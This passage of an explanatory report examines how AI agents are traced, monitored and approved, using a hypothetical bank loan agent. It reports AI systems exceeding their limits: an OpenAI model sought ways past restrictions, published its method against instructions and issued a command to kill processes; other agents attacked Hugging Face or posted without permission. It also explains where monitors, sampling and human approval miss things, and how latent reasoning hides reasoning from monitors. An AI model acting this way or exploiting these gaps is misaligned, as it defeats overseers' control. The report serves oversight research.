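| XPerf's tracer | Model calls and tool calls | Requests to agent applications | 0.1% |
| AgentSight | Model traffic and operating-system activity | Three tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent; three runs each | 0.4% to 4.9% |
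| AgentSight, as tested by Bao and colleagues | Same | Three similar tasks with Claude Code; five runs each | 1.7% to 4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | Same, plus labels on files and connections | Same | 4.5% to 8.0% |

The difference is probably because a web search finishes in a fraction of a second and can involve thousands of spans, while an agent spends most of its time waiting for a model to generate text. At these percentages, recording would add between 0.4 and 32 seconds to the bank's 400-second task, compared with 100 seconds for half-second blocking checks.

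The individual percentages for AgentSight and AgentLoupe are uncertain because an agent rarely does the same task the same way twice. When Wang and colleagues ran a coding agent twice on identical requests, the number of model calls per request differed by 12.9 on average, or about three-quarters of the usual number. Three or five runs are too few to average out differences that large. In one test by Bao and colleagues, the computer even finished slightly faster with a reduced version of AgentLoupe running than with no recording. The safest conclusion is that full recording slows an agent by somewhere between almost nothing and a tenth, and that recording from the operating system slows it more than recording calls does.

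Storage is a bigger concern for large services than for the bank. XPerf's traces averaged 4.6 megabytes per request, and the largest was about 27. If the bank's traces averaged the same size, a thousand applications a day would take up 4.6 gigabytes, and six months of them would fit on one ordinary disk. A service with ten million runs a day would produce 46 terabytes daily, and its operators might be tempted to throw most of the data away. Most of the volume is text going into and out of the model, which made up about three-quarters of the data XPerf wrote to disk. Leaving this text out would save a lot of space, but reviewers could no longer see what the agent had read or written, only that it had acted.

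### What sampling loses

The simplest kind of sampling is head sampling, where the software decides at the start of a run whether to record it. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* argues for this on the grounds that engineers don't need to see every request if most succeed without errors or long delays. Sigelman and colleagues add that in a very busy service, anything notable that happens once will happen thousands of times.

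This reasoning is sound for slow web pages, but much weaker for rare and harmful mistakes. If the software records a share $p$ of runs at random and a fault occurs in $k$ runs, the chance that it records none of the faulty ones is

$$(1 - p)^k$$

With a 1% sample and ten faulty runs, the chance that the bank records none of them is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. It would take about 300 faulty runs to give the bank a 95% chance of recording at least one. If the agent mixed up two applicants once a day, that would take almost ten months. Whatever the sample showed about the agent in general, the bank would have no trace of the disputed decision for 99 out of 100 applicants who complained.

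A random sample is better for finding patterns that appear only across many runs. After a year the bank would have about 3,650 sampled applications, enough to reveal a large gap in rejection rates between two parts of town, though not a small one.

Tail sampling avoids the problem by recording every run and deciding at the end which traces to keep, so the software can keep every run that failed or took unusually long. But this saves only long-term storage, because the machines still have to record and send everything. All the spans of a trace have to reach the same service, which holds them until the trace is complete, and this adds network traffic and takes up memory (*Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces*, 2021). In *The Benefit of Hindsight*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that tail sampling could halve the number of requests a system handled, and estimated that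 it needs 100 times the collecting capacity of a 1% head sample.

An alternative system called Hindsight records continuously, with each machine keeping trace data in its own memory and overwriting the oldest. When one machine detects a symptom, such as an error or a long delay, it alerts the others that handled the same request, and they all send the trace data they still have for it to a central store. Recording adds only billionths of a second per entry, and the central store receives only the traces of requests that showed a symptom.

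Hindsight works only if software detects a symptom before the trace data is discarded. Zhang and colleagues expect machines to keep data for as little as tens of seconds, which is enough for a web request but not for an agent that works for seven minutes. Operators could enlarge the memory, since agents produce little data per second. Mistakes that produce no error are a harder problem. If an agent wrongly rejects an applicant, everything appears to have worked until she complains three weeks later. An operator could use a monitor's flag as the trigger, so that a first check that takes little compute, as in a cascade, decides which traces to save, but the traces of any mistakes the monitor missed would then be lost.

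A bank this size does not need to run these risks. Sigelman and colleagues note that services with only dozens of requests per second can trace every request, and the bank receives about one application every minute and a half.

### Reviewing whole runs

A record is of little use for catching mistakes until someone reads it. For long runs, the reader increasingly has to be another model. It also has to read the run as a whole, because every step can look acceptable and the result can still be one nobody would have approved.

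OpenAI came to this view after trouble with one of its own models, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The model was built to work on its own for very long periods, and OpenAI had given it to a limited number of staff. It was more persistent than earlier models and kept looking for ways past the limits on what it could do. OpenAI withdrew it, retrained it and added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting round a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

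To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and that the ones they missed were all low-severity. This is thin evidence, because OpenAI gives no catch rate, false alarm rate or time from action to alert, and the replays came from failures it already knew about. One of the "low-severity" misses was also a command to kill every process in the model's environment that it had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out.

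By September 2026 OpenAI had extended this kind of monitoring to its customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model at the time, reports that the company monitors every use of the model for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost". This resembles OpenAI's internal monitoring, which covers full runs, including the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning. How useful that text is for monitoring depends on how readable it is and how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning.

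OpenAI does not publish the size of the compute cost, but simple arithmetic suggests why it could be large. Suppose a monitor rereads the whole run from the beginning each time it checks. If it checks after each of $n$ equally long steps, it reads

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

steps in all. For the bank's agent, with 200 steps of two seconds each, the choices look like this:

| The monitor checks | Steps it reads in total | Time a bad first step goes unread |
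|---|---|---|
| After every step | 20,100 | Almost none |
| After every 20 steps | 1,100 | 38 seconds |
| Once, at the end | 200 | 398 seconds |

Checking every 20 steps therefore cuts the reading by about 95% and delays the discovery of a bad step by well under a minute. A monitor can also keep its intermediate results between checks, as Anthropic's output classifier does, which would bring even the figure in the first row much closer to 200. The agent doesn't wait for any of these checks unless the monitor pauses it.

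### Two hours at Meta

The agent incident at Meta in March 2026 illustrates what detection delay means in practice. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on reporting by The Information, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. The answer was wrong, and when an employee followed it, large amounts of company data became accessible to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. Meta classed the incident as "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

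ITPro reports that the data was exposed for over two hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* gives "nearly two hours", and the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) gives about two. These figures include both the time Meta took to notice the exposure and the time it took to close the access. At a thousand applications a day, the bank's agent would process about 80 in two hours.

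Monitoring the agent's tool calls more closely might not have shortened those two hours, because the agent only posted a message. An employee followed its advice and made the change that exposed the data. To catch the mistake by monitoring the agent, someone would have had to notice that it was posting without permission before anyone followed the advice. After that, the people monitoring who had access to the data were best placed to notice the exposure.

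Detection can also take much longer. OpenAI reports that its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July 2026, and that the company discovered their probable role on 20 July.

### What a reviewer can still undo

How much a delay matters depends on the action. The bank's agent might make any of these mistakes:

| Mistake | What a reviewer can do later | What may remain |
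|---|---|---|
| Overwrites an applicant's address | Restore the old one, if a log or backup holds it | Letters that went to the wrong address |
| Rejects a sound application | Reopen it | The applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate |
| Pays a loan into the wrong account | Ask for the money back | The recipient may have withdrawn it |
| Emails one applicant's bank statements to another | Ask the recipient to delete them | The recipient has read them |

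The bank can fully undo a change inside its own systems if it kept the earlier version. This is a reason to record content as well as timings, since an entry that reads "address updated" doesn't include the old address. Once the effects reach other people, the bank's ability to repair them depends on what those people have done since, and each hour of delay makes a full repair less likely.

Published information is the hardest to take back. OpenAI's long-running model was attempting a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and OpenAI had told it to post the results only to an internal channel. The model also posted its method on the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly removed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries credit the method. An Anthropic model produced one of them after finding the entry and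 building on it. Nobody was hurt, but if the model had posted customer records, a monitor that reacted within minutes could not have undone any copies people had already made.

So the bank could reasonably review file updates after its agent makes them, but hold payments and outgoing messages until a check has finished.

### How long to keep logs, and who may read them

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, track the system's performance after release, and monitor its operation. The Act does not specify a format, and it lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Logs from these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people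 who verified the result.

Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Both articles allow other laws, in particular data protection law, to set a different period.

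The Act does not mention sampling. A 1% sample would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of identifying risks, because it would miss most rare faults. The six-month minimum is short for some purposes. An applicant who learns in the eighth month that the bank confused her with someone else might find that the bank has lawfully deleted the evidence.

Six months can be a long time to keep private data, however. A full trace of her application holds her income, her debts and anything else she told the agent. Google's engineers faced a milder version of this problem. Sigelman and colleagues had Dapper store the name of each operation but not its data, because the data might include things that even the company's own engineers should not see. Developers could choose to add more detail. This worked because the engineers mainly wanted to know what was slow. A reviewer checking whether the bank's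 agent treated an applicant fairly needs the kind of data that Dapper left out.

Recording from the operating system makes this worse, since tools such as AgentSight capture readable copies of everything that passes between the agent and its model. A store of such records is also a tempting target for attackers. If someone mistakenly gave the wrong employees access to it, as happened with other data at Meta, those employees could read about every customer in one place.

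One reply to the privacy objection is to monitor in real time without storing anything, which can replace some logs but not those that people need later. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer may choose not to store what users enter, to respect their privacy. However, a monitor that judges whole runs has to hold each run in memory at least until it ends. If the bank kept nothing, it could not investigate a complaint, look for patterns of discrimination that emerge slowly or meet the Act's logging duties.

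To store less, the tracing tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* can record a short preview of each prompt, or a "hash", a string of characters calculated from the text. In a dispute, if the applicant still has her own copy of a message, the bank can recalculate its hash to check whether the agent received exactly that text. But a hash gives little protection to short, predictable entries. Someone who knows that a hashed field contains a yearly income can hash every plausible figure until one matches.

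The bank could also keep a bare record of every run and save the full text only when a monitor flags something. This protects privacy only if the monitor rarely raises false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1% per call, and if the alarms are independent of each other, the chance that a harmless application with 200 calls triggers at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

The bank would then store the financial details of 87% of its blameless applicants. At a rate of 0.05% per call, it would store those of about 10%.

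## Waiting for a person to understand and approve

If the bank wants to hold each payment until a check has finished, it can have a person do the checking. The agent stops before it pays out a loan and shows an employee the amount, the account and its reasons for paying. She reads them, approves or refuses, and the agent carries on. The applicant's extra wait is

$$t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{decide}}$$

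Queueing time lasts until the employee opens the request, reading time until she understands it, and decision time until she answers.

A better screen can shorten the reading, and a clear policy can shorten the decision. Queueing time depends mostly on how busy the employee is, and it grows faster than her workload. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard formula for a single reviewer gives the average queueing time as

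$$t_{\text{queue}} = \frac{\rho}{1 - \rho} \times s$$

where $s$ is the average length of a review and $\rho$ is the share of her time that reviews take up. With reviews of five minutes, the formula gives:

| Requests per hour | Share of her time taken up | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 9.6 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 11.4 | 95% | 95 minutes |

The number of requests doesn't quite double from the first row to the last, but the wait becomes 19 times as long. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents work with other companies' agents, calls what happens next "oversight saturation", a state in which agents act faster than people can review them. It warns that repeated requests wear down scrutiny until approval becomes a reflex. This can go unnoticed for a long time before anything harmful gets through.

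### How carefully people read the requests

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these high rates don't prove that users were careless.

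Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the approval prompt for one ordinary command instead showed the text of a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

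Approval fatigue, the usual name for this decline, explains only part of the result, because testers let through about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. They were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so a programmer at work might check more carefully. The company was also about to replace these prompts, so it had an interest in showing that they worked badly.

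Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person who approves an agent's actions is usually the same person who wants the work finished, so each careful reading delays her own result. They also cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

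Many users of Claude Code avoid some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands through, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. People do pay attention to some requests, though. They rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. A user may reject a plan only because she prefers another approach, but she must have read enough of it to disagree.

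### What changed with auto mode

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on several subscription plans, in place of the prompts. In this mode, Claude Code reads files and edits the user's project without asking. A classifier checks riskier actions before they run, in a cascade much like those that screen chatbot replies. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

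The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved but would have allowed six that they stopped. It did worse in an earlier test on 52 risky actions from real sessions, missing 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work may not want it to overwrite the project's history. The classifier has to infer from her messages an intention she already knows. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step back for people who read every prompt carefully, and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

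Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes for review, which is the best available figure on speed but has the same limitation.

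### Is a rushed approval better than none?

Some people consider approval the safest arrangement, with good reason, because a person checks the action before any money or data is lost and may have knowledge that the system lacks.

The argument assumes that the person reads the request. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A programmer who gives each prompt five seconds and stops 13.6% of the dangerous commands spends about ten hours on prompts for every one she stops. If she took 30 seconds over each prompt and stopped 90%, she would spend about nine hours. These figures, except the 13.6%, are invented for illustration, but they suggest that rushing may save no time per dangerous command stopped, and it lets 86% of them through.

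In some systems the person has no real power to refuse. Manheim and Homewood describe jobs that consist of approving decisions a computer has already made, and call the result a "veneer of human oversight". Attackers may also try to exhaust a reviewer with requests or mislead her with a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

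Approval is therefore safest when requests are few and the person has time to understand each one. Designers can reduce the number of requests by choosing which actions need approval and by making each request cover more. The bank's employee could approve a plan for the whole application, or review ten related changes together to see how they fit. Approving 200 tool calls at ten seconds each would take her 33 minutes, while approving a plan might take two. But the agent can depart from the plan after she approves it, so software has to check its later actions against the plan.

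A person sometimes needs to change a request before approving it. The *Singapore Consensus* describes two options in Amazon's service for building agents. The agent can ask for confirmation, or hand control back so that a person can change the details or add information before the action goes ahead. If the bank's agent had the right applicant but the wrong account number, the employee could correct the number instead of refusing the payment and waiting for the agent to try again.

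### Supervising and interrupting

Instead of approving each step, the employee can let the bank's agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. This check is non-blocking, so the applicant waits only if the employee interrupts the agent. If the employee needs 15 seconds to notice and understand a problem, the agent will have made about seven more calls before she stops it.

Programmers seem to move towards this way of working as they gain experience. An Anthropic study found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. The *Singapore Consensus* takes this as a sign that oversight changes form with experience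 rather than disappearing. That may be right, but people who stop approving actions in advance will also have more mistakes left to interrupt.

Agents can also stop on their own when they are unsure. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an investment society's forum repost of the same study's main findings, reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These stops direct the user's attention to where the agent is unsure, but they cannot help with mistakes the agent makes confidently.

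The same study found that, over three months, Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Few people can watch closely for 45 minutes when almost nothing goes wrong.

### Losing the practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave operators to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. To take over well, operators need a feel for how the process behaves, which they get from running it every day. Automation removes that practice, so in an emergency they face an unusually difficult situation with less recent experience than they had before automation.

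An employee who handles thirty loan applications a day might notice at once that a payslip looks wrong. After a year of approving an agent's payments instead, she would probably be slower to notice, and a colleague hired during that year might never have learned to spot it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents cause the same loss, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also fear a feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and agents trained on those approvals learn to write smooth summaries that discourage close reading.

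Mitchell and colleagues' position paper contains no new experiment. Much of its evidence concerns people who use AI to do their own work, such as writing essays, so applying it to people who review an agent's work is partly an inference. To the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine's user only has to judge a result, while an agent's user has to follow a plan as the agent carries it out. That difference is real, but it doesn't settle how much skill people lose, or how fast. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is evidence of fatigue within a session, but not of skill loss over a year.

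The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose take up staff time. Employees would regularly process some applications without the agent, take breaks and rotate between tasks. The bank could also plant known errors among the requests and give a reviewer a rest when she missed an error, or check whether she was approving faster while the cases got harder. Making the agent observable this way would mean monitoring the employees too, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could use to judge performance.

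### Whether seeing more of the reasoning slows people down

The bank also has to decide how much of the agent's reasoning to show. More detail takes longer to read, but it may save the employee from working things out herself. Psychologists have tested this under the name "automation transparency", mostly in simulated military tasks. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments published before 2021. The review, which predates today's AI agents, found that transparency generally helped, usually without adding mental workload, though the effects differed between tasks and displays.

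In three newer experiments, students did versions of the same task, choosing the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiment, and *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports the other two.

| Experiment | Participants | What the screen showed | Time taken for correct decisions |
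|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | 142, in three groups | No added information; the system's scores for each vehicle; or the scores and how it had calculated them | 14.2, 19.9 and 15.7 seconds |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, first | 73, who all saw both versions | Little or much of the system's reasoning, in mixed order | No detectable difference |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, second | 88, who all saw both versions | Little or much of the system's reasoning, in separate blocks | Slightly faster with more reasoning |

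The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Gegoff and colleagues found that the scores alone slowed people by nearly six seconds. Adding the calculation recovered most of that time, perhaps because simple symbols on the graph let people check a score without redoing the sum. The remaining 1.5-second gap between the fullest display and no added information is small enough to be chance. Both experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues compared less information with more, and neither had a group without added information.

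So showing more doesn't have to slow the reader down, at least on a well-designed graph. But an agent's reasoning is usually long text, which is harder to take in at a glance.

For an approval step, however, it matters more whether people refuse the right requests. Tatasciore and colleagues combined six of their group's experiments and found that fuller information led to faster correct decisions and better overall accuracy. Accuracy improved because people accepted good advice more often. They did not get better at rejecting bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the system. In the two new experiments, the system gave bad advice on 20% of missions. If only one in a thousand of an agent's requests is bad, people are likely to be even more inclined to agree.

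Letting people choose how much to see did not solve this. In the two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants asked for the fuller display on only 41% of missions, mostly the ones they found difficult, and did no better than when they had no choice.

An explanation would help most under time pressure, but the evidence on whether it does is thin and discouraging. All three experiments had time limits, between 24 and 60 seconds, but none varied its limit to test the effect. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier work in which transparency did not offset the loss of accuracy caused by high time pressure. Mitchell and colleagues add that people under mental strain fall back on shortcuts, and that an explanation can itself become a reason to agree before they have formed a view.

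One remedy they suggest is for the reviewer to record her own judgement before she sees the agent's. This takes time, and leaving out the recommendation can also reduce accuracy. When Gegoff and colleagues left it out, participants were slightly better at noticing errors in the information (94% compared with 93%). But they chose the right vehicle less often (85% compared with 89%), and their correct decisions took 1.3 seconds longer. It might make sense for a bank to have reviewers record their judgement first for a sample of payments or for the largest ones.

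### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. For the bank's agent, the duty would start in December 2027. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
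- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The Act requires a person to approve every decision only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The bank could comply by having employees supervise the system and interrupt it, if they had the means to do both. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

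Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what an overseer should be able to do but barely cover whether she can do it at each decision. The Act doesn't limit how many requests one employee may handle or set a minimum time for each. A bank could train its staff about over-reliance and then assign them so many payments that they have only five seconds for each. Whether a regulator would accept this as "effective" oversight is uncertain.

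### A driverless car at a dark traffic light

These requirements are hard to apply to driverless cars, because a car in traffic cannot wait for a person to understand the situation. At 50 kilometres per hour, it covers about 14 metres every second. If a remote worker took 14 seconds to decide, as the fastest group of students did, the car would travel nearly 200 metres. She could not prevent a collision two seconds away, however transparent the system was.

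European law takes account of this. The AI Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate vehicle legislation, which has to take Article 14 into account. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, allow a remote operator to assist but not to drive. The car's own software has to keep control and stop the car if necessary. The remote operator can then help with less urgent decisions, such as whether to go round a fallen tree.

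Waiting for a person's approval can cause problems even after a car has stopped. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in at once that they formed a backlog, and some cars stood still long enough to add to the congestion.

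Article 14 does not apply in San Francisco, which is outside the EU's jurisdiction, but the incident is a useful test of its requirements. The remote workers could presumably understand a dark traffic light and tell a car to proceed, but they did not have time to reach every request. A stop button would not have helped, since the cars had already stopped, and a car standing in a junction may endanger people waiting for an ambulance stuck behind it, even if its own passengers are safe. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively. It also said it would revise the confirmation requests, which dated from its early deployment, to suit its larger fleet.

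## Keeping a model's reasoning readable

When an agent works too fast for people to follow, software can still read its chain of thought (its written reasoning). Suppose the bank's agent is about to reject an applicant. Its tool calls show a credit check followed by a rejection, which looks normal. Its chain of thought might show that two files have the applicant's name and that the agent has assumed the newer one is hers. A monitor that read this could stop the rejection before it went out.

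*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's reasoning can reveal more than its answer. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding good final answers and mostly don't grade the reasoning directly, so the reasoning can contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

Monitorability measures how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what it can see, such as the chain of thought. It is a looser standard than faithfulness, which requires the chain of thought to be a true account of how the model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) requires at minimum that, whenever a harmful action needs reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning appears in a form the monitor can read.

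A monitor hardly needs the model's reasoning to judge some actions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough on their own. Deliberately poor work is much harder to recognise without the reasoning, because it looks like an honest mistake.

### The time that written reasoning takes

A model generates each token from the ones before it, so it has to write its reasoning in sequence. At 100 tokens a second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning take

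$$\frac{2{,}000}{100} = 20\ \text{s}$$

All of this time is on the critical path because the answer depends on the reasoning. If the bank's agent reasoned at this length before each of its 200 tool calls, it would spend 4,000 seconds, or more than an hour, reasoning.

Models reason in writing because it improves their answers, and the monitor reads text that would exist anyway, so observability doesn't account for all of that hour. Keeping the reasoning readable adds only the extra time this method takes compared with the fastest alternative that gives equally good answers. If no faster method gives equally good answers, readability adds no time.

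The bank could save time by having the agent reason at length only before risky steps, such as a payment or a rejection. With five of these steps, the reasoning would take 100 seconds. But the agent may have confused the two applicants much earlier, during a routine lookup for which it wrote almost no reasoning.

### Longer reasoning and the monitorability tax

To measure monitorability, OpenAI uses tests that Guan and colleagues at the company published in 2025 as *Monitoring Monitorability*. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The system card describes three kinds of test:

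- The researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- The model solves a problem that has few valid solutions, such as a proof that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.
- The model produces something with a property the researchers can check, such as code that cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict that property.

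The score, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it, is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases it should flag and correctly passes 90% of the others scores 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything would catch every case but score zero. The formula treats the two rates alike, which may not suit the bank. If the first monitor checked a thousand harmless applications a day, it would wrongly send about a hundred of them to an employee.

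Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, and OpenAI found the same when it repeated the tests on newer models. Monitors that could read the reasoning also did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs.

A developer can therefore buy monitorability with time. Instead of a large model that reasons briefly, it can use a smaller model that reasons for longer and reaches the same level of capability. The extra cost of running the smaller model this way is the "monitorability tax". An example with invented figures shows how it might work:

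| | Larger model, short reasoning | Smaller model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 500 | 2,000 |
| Computing per token (larger model = 1) | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total computing | 500 | 600 |
| Tokens per second | 100 | 200 |
| Time spent reasoning | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |

Here the smaller model needs 20% more computing but takes twice as long. A company that looked only at its computing bill would underestimate how much longer its users have to wait.

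Shorter reasoning, however, is not always harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a variant of Google's Gemma that drafts and refines a block of text as a whole, rather than writing one token at a time. The variant wrote less reasoning than the ordinary Gemma in every test but was about as easy to monitor. This may be partly because it still writes the blocks one after another, each building on the last. The researchers also suspect that it sometimes reasons in ways its text does not reveal.

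### Reasoning that never becomes text

In latent reasoning, the model keeps its intermediate steps as internal states, which are long lists of numbers, rather than writing them out in words. It feeds each state back in as the starting point for the next step. A few of these steps can replace hundreds of tokens.

The time savings are considerable. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system that cut its output from 2,840 tokens per case to 122 and its processing time for 1,000 cases from 1,020 seconds to 295, with recommendations of similar quality. *LoRi* (2026) reports answers five to seven times as fast on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A speed-up of two to seven times would cut the 20 seconds of reasoning in the earlier example to roughly three to ten seconds.

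Models that reason without writing out their steps are often slightly less accurate. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports that a method called CODI answered twice as fast as written reasoning and kept 94% of written reasoning's accuracy, while the paper's own method kept 97% at 3.9 times the speed. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) claims to have closed the accuracy gap on school maths problems for a model with 3 billion parameters, with a thinking phase 2.5 times as fast. These tests used small models and mostly simple problems, so they are weak evidence of how the largest models would perform.

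A model can also combine the two methods. *LaTER* (2026) has a model explore a problem internally and then write out a check of its solution. On a set of competition maths problems, this raised accuracy from 70.0% to 73.3% and cut the number of tokens by about a third. A monitor could read the check, but not the ideas the model had considered and dropped.

### What a monitor can still detect

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how much harder it is to monitor a model that doesn't write out its reasoning. They compared four versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. One version wrote out its reasoning, one answered without reasoning, and two reasoned internally, one using CODI and the other a related method, SIM-CoT.

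Each model answered every question twice, once normally and once with a hint from the user suggesting an answer. If the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, the researchers counted the model as relying on it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to determine whether the hint had changed the answer. The bank has a similar problem when an applicant mentions that another lender has already approved her and it wants to know whether the remark swayed the agent.

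The suggested answer was always correct. A wrong one would have made the monitor's task too easy, because the models rarely gave that particular wrong answer without the hint. Some models did not use the hints at first, so the researchers trained all four to use them.

They then tried several monitors, including a language model trained to read the text and spot reliance on hints, and an activation probe that scored the model as it gave its answer. The table shows how these two did on question sets that differed from their training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

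| Model | Maths: text monitor | Maths: probe | Social situations: text monitor | Social situations: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Latent reasoning (CODI) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Latent reasoning (SIM-CoT) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The text monitor could read only the final answer for the last three models. Written reasoning helped the monitor in maths because, when the model had relied on the hint, its answer disagreed with its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On everyday questions, the model could usually write a plausible argument for whatever the user had suggested, so the text was much less useful to the monitor.

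Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written or latent. Their results on familiar questions support this. But on the unfamiliar questions about social situations, the probes for the two latent models lost 0.17 and 0.25 points, while the probe for the written-reasoning model lost 0.05.

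The researchers also tried to translate the internal states back into text. A monitor trained on one such translation did about as well in maths as a monitor reading ordinary written reasoning. The translations for the everyday questions were mostly unreadable fragments.

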